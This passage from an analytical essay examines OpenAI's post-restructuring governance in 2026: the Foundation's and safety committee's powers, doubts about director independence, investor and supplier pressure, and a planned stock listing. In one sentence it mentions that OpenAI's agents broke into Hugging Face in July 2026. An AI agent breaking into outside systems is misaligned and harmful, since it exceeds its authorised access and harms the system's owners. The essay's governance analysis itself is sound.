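| **OpenAI Foundation** | Can enforce its contract and remove the PBC's directors | Can replace the committee's members |
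| **Attorneys general** | Can sue over the broken commitments | Can sue if the Foundation's directors breached their duty to the mission |
| **Large shareholders** | Can sue the PBC's directors for neglecting the mission, but have little reason to | The same, if the PBC's directors also neglected the mission |
| **Safety staff** | Can report a serious danger to the state, with legal protection | The same |
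| **The public** | Can complain to the attorneys general | The same; people harmed by the model could seek damages |

Investors who disliked the delay would have a weak case, because the PBC's founding document requires directors to ignore shareholders' financial interests in such decisions. Investors could try to remove some PBC directors, but not Kolter or Christiano, who answer only to the Foundation.

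Management is unlikely to defy the committee openly, however, and would more probably try to persuade it with evidence that comes mostly from the company. Management might offer better monitoring and a smaller launch, and the committee might reasonably accept. The committee may therefore influence releases even if it never formally halts a model, but the public can't tell whether it is bargaining hard or approving everything.

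### Whether the directors are independent enough

Critics mostly accept that the Foundation has real powers. They doubt that its directors will use them.

When the restructuring took effect, every director of the Foundation except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board, Altman included. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* describes the Foundation's directors as people "who largely defer to Altman." A director on both boards has to serve the mission at the Foundation and, except on safety matters, balance it against shareholders' interests at the PBC. The Foundation's power to dismiss the PBC's directors is also weaker because most of its own directors would have to dismiss themselves.

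Not For Private Gain argues that if those directors put the company first, the Foundation's control would be "effectively meaningless" and would mainly protect the directors from large shareholders such as Microsoft. The campaign cites a February 2025 Financial Times report that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover by Musk. So management may have had its own reasons to accept nonprofit control. That makes OpenAI's acceptance of the Foundation's legal rights poor evidence of its devotion to the mission, though it doesn't weaken the rights themselves.

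The states tried to reduce the conflict by requiring most of the PBC's directors to be independent and people who sit on both boards to attend annual training about their separate duties. But the PBC's own board decides who counts as independent, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps give the training. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI treats some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations. It cites The OpenAI Files, a website that collects criticism of the company and has a page on its chief executive's and directors' conflicts of interest. For example, a director whose business buys OpenAI's models might want to stay on good terms with the company's management.

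The Foundation's wealth may also make its directors less cautious. Besides its 26 percent stake, then worth about $130 billion, the Foundation has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. A tenfold rise would value the company at roughly $5 trillion, ignoring any new shares. Not For Private Gain argues that this gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed.

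The warrant probably matters little for a short delay, since three months is a small part of 15 years and a disaster could destroy the value of the shares. It would matter more if OpenAI had to keep its Charter promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival, because the Foundation could then lose the extra shares altogether. Not For Private Gain adds that the promise isn't legally binding on the PBC, since OpenAI didn't write it into the company's certificate of incorporation.

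Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen goes further, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). He overlooks that the nonprofit's directors fired the chief executive in November 2023, but since they had to take him back within days, this exception does little to refute Weissman.

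Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wants the committee to be more independent, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*. EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its assets to a fully independent charity. This would have removed most of the directors' conflicts of interest. But unless the charity kept a veto over releases, it could have criticised OpenAI's models but not stopped them. The attorneys general chose to keep the veto inside an organisation with conflicts of interest.

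In a May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that it was and would remain "fully compliant with its legal obligations." When it completed the restructuring, it claimed to have "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry." But OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

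Jennings said the new structure "requires primacy for safety and security." Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office had secured concessions to protect charitable assets and prioritise safety. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff dismissed the agreement as "a hastily arranged deal" (Bloomberg Law, *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025), but Jennings's review took more than a year, and she hired independent lawyers and a financial adviser. Even Not For Private Gain, which thinks the restructuring contradicts OpenAI's charitable mission, calls the final version "a substantial improvement" on the original plan.

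Little public evidence shows how the committee behaves under pressure. Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the new arrangement faced its "most significant test yet" nine months after the restructuring, in July 2026, the month OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*, relayed a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases such as GPT-6 Astra. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not respond when TechCrunch asked for his views. He may have had good legal reasons to stay quiet, but the public still didn't know how his committee had reached its decision on a model rated "Critical" for hacking.

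Anthropic has tried to separate oversight from money more completely than OpenAI has. As the company described its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic and would eventually choose a majority of its directors. The OpenAI Foundation, by contrast, gets richer when OpenAI's models sell well. But the Anthropic trustees' main power is to choose directors, not to halt a particular release, and a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's rules without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's arrangement keeps overseers more independent, but OpenAI's gives them more direct power to stop a model.

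### SoftBank, Amazon and other investors

Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026), and Microsoft's $13 billion is now a small part of that. Microsoft still had by far the largest stake of any outside investor after the restructuring, worth roughly $135 billion. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion.

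SoftBank had already shown that investors other than Microsoft can affect how OpenAI governs itself. It had promised $40 billion, half of it on condition that OpenAI restructure and lift the caps on investors' returns. OpenAI had been planning to restructure since at least 2022, but SoftBank's condition made it expensive for the nonprofit's directors to refuse or delay.

Having several investors protects OpenAI from interests that only one of them has. In 2023 Microsoft's executives objected to possible directors with ties to Google and Amazon. Amazon would now have good reason to resent such an objection, and OpenAI could more easily reject it. OpenAI could also survive the loss of one partner's money or computing power more easily than in 2023, when it depended on Microsoft for most of both.

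But having several investors can't protect OpenAI from an interest they all share. If the committee delayed a model, Microsoft, Amazon and SoftBank would all wait longer for the revenue, and none of them would gain by defending the delay. Some might have more to lose than Microsoft, and an investor whose own value depends heavily on OpenAI will find it hard to be patient. In June 2026, a report that OpenAI might postpone its stock market listing "knocked SoftBank and the banks," according to *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (Dina, 2026).

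Some of these investors are also suppliers. OpenAI has promised to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft and has a partnership with Amazon, and SoftBank is a partner in the Stargate data centres. Spreading orders among suppliers makes it harder for any of them to cut OpenAI off. But OpenAI must keep finding money to pay for these large commitments. A delay that would cost a small laboratory a few sales could leave OpenAI paying for data centres that aren't earning anything.

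OpenAI therefore still needs investors' approval, even if it doesn't depend on any one investor as much as it once depended on Microsoft. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI makes revenue its ‘north star’ ahead of its planned IPO* that the company expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and has struggled to close a $20 billion funding round. At that rate, $20 billion would last a little over five months.

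### Microsoft and OpenAI still need each other

OpenAI was still warning prospective investors in early 2026 that it relied on Microsoft for much of its financing and computing power. The April 2026 agreement let OpenAI sell its products on any cloud but didn't cancel the $250 billion commitment, and no customer can quickly move that much computing elsewhere.

Microsoft would also suffer if OpenAI failed, losing most of the value of its stake, a very large customer, and the source of future models for its AI products. Its licence would let it keep using the models it already had, but they would soon be out of date. Microsoft is now allowed to develop AGI on its own, which should gradually reduce its reliance on OpenAI.

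Because the two companies depend on each other, Microsoft is unlikely to threaten to cut off OpenAI's computing power over a three-month safety delay. The threat wouldn't be believable, since carrying it out would hurt Microsoft more than waiting. But both companies have reason to want the model on sale, so Microsoft may not need threats. Unless it feared being blamed for a disaster, it could press for a release by telling OpenAI that customers were waiting and asking when the model would be ready.

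### The planned stock market listing

As of December 2026, six months after its confidential filing, OpenAI is still private. On December 8, its president, Greg Brockman, said that 2027 was the most likely year for a listing (Lichtenberg, 2026, *OpenAI's 'leader in waiting' Greg Brockman on going public*).

In September, Altman told Fortune that it would be an ill-advised moment to go public "given everything happening with safety." Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, calls this the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI wouldn't list in 2026. Garfinkle thinks the safety fears are valid but wonders whether it is easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. Dina had reported in June that Altman was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, so he may well have had both reasons for waiting.

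A stock market listing would force OpenAI to disclose much more about its business. Listed companies must publish audited accounts and quarterly results and promptly disclose major events, and investors can sue if a company misleads them. OpenAI would have to describe its dependence on Microsoft and other partners, and its directors' business dealings with the company. If executives exaggerated how well they had tested a model, shareholders could sue them, in addition to any criticism from researchers.

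However, these rules exist to help people decide whether to buy shares. OpenAI would have to disclose a safety problem large enough to affect its value, but not the size of its models, their training data or the results of every test. A listing would therefore give the public more information about OpenAI's contracts and conflicts of interest than about its technology or routine safety matters.

A public listing would also let far more people sue to enforce the PBC's duties. Shareholders of a listed company can sue if they own 2 percent of it or $2 million of its shares, whichever is less. A pension fund or a group of concerned individuals could afford this. But shareholders who wanted higher profits could also sue on the grounds that directors had given the mission too much weight, except on safety and security, where directors must ignore profits.

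OpenAI is already under pressure to grow before its listing. Lichtenberg reports that by the end of November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook. On December 3 Brockman told employees in a memo that "time-discounted revenue" would replace weekly users as the company's most important measure. He asked them to consider a project's effect on revenue before pursuing it, and to plan most projects around six months rather than two years.

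Time-discounted revenue gives less weight to money that arrives later, but the discount alone would make a safety delay only slightly less attractive. At an illustrative rate of 20 percent a year, postponing a model's revenue by a month would reduce the measure by about 1.5 percent. OpenAI would lose far more if its customers switched to Anthropic during the delay. According to Constantin, Anthropic's revenue had already overtaken OpenAI's in the second quarter.

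Brockman wrote that OpenAI should "lean into the pressures that correlate with running a disciplined business," but he did not tell employees to put revenue above safety. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026) adds that he told staff to resist pressures that got in the way of the mission. He said the company would keep making some long-term investments, such as using AI to develop drugs.

This memo is stronger evidence of commercial pressure than the $100 million target of 2022, because employees who follow it would consider revenue when choosing what to work on. It isn't evidence that OpenAI has weakened a safeguard. But the rule against considering shareholders' interests on safety matters applies to directors and the committee, not to the managers who decide which tests to build. If a manager dropped a safety test because it would bring in no revenue, the committee might never learn that anyone had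 proposed it.
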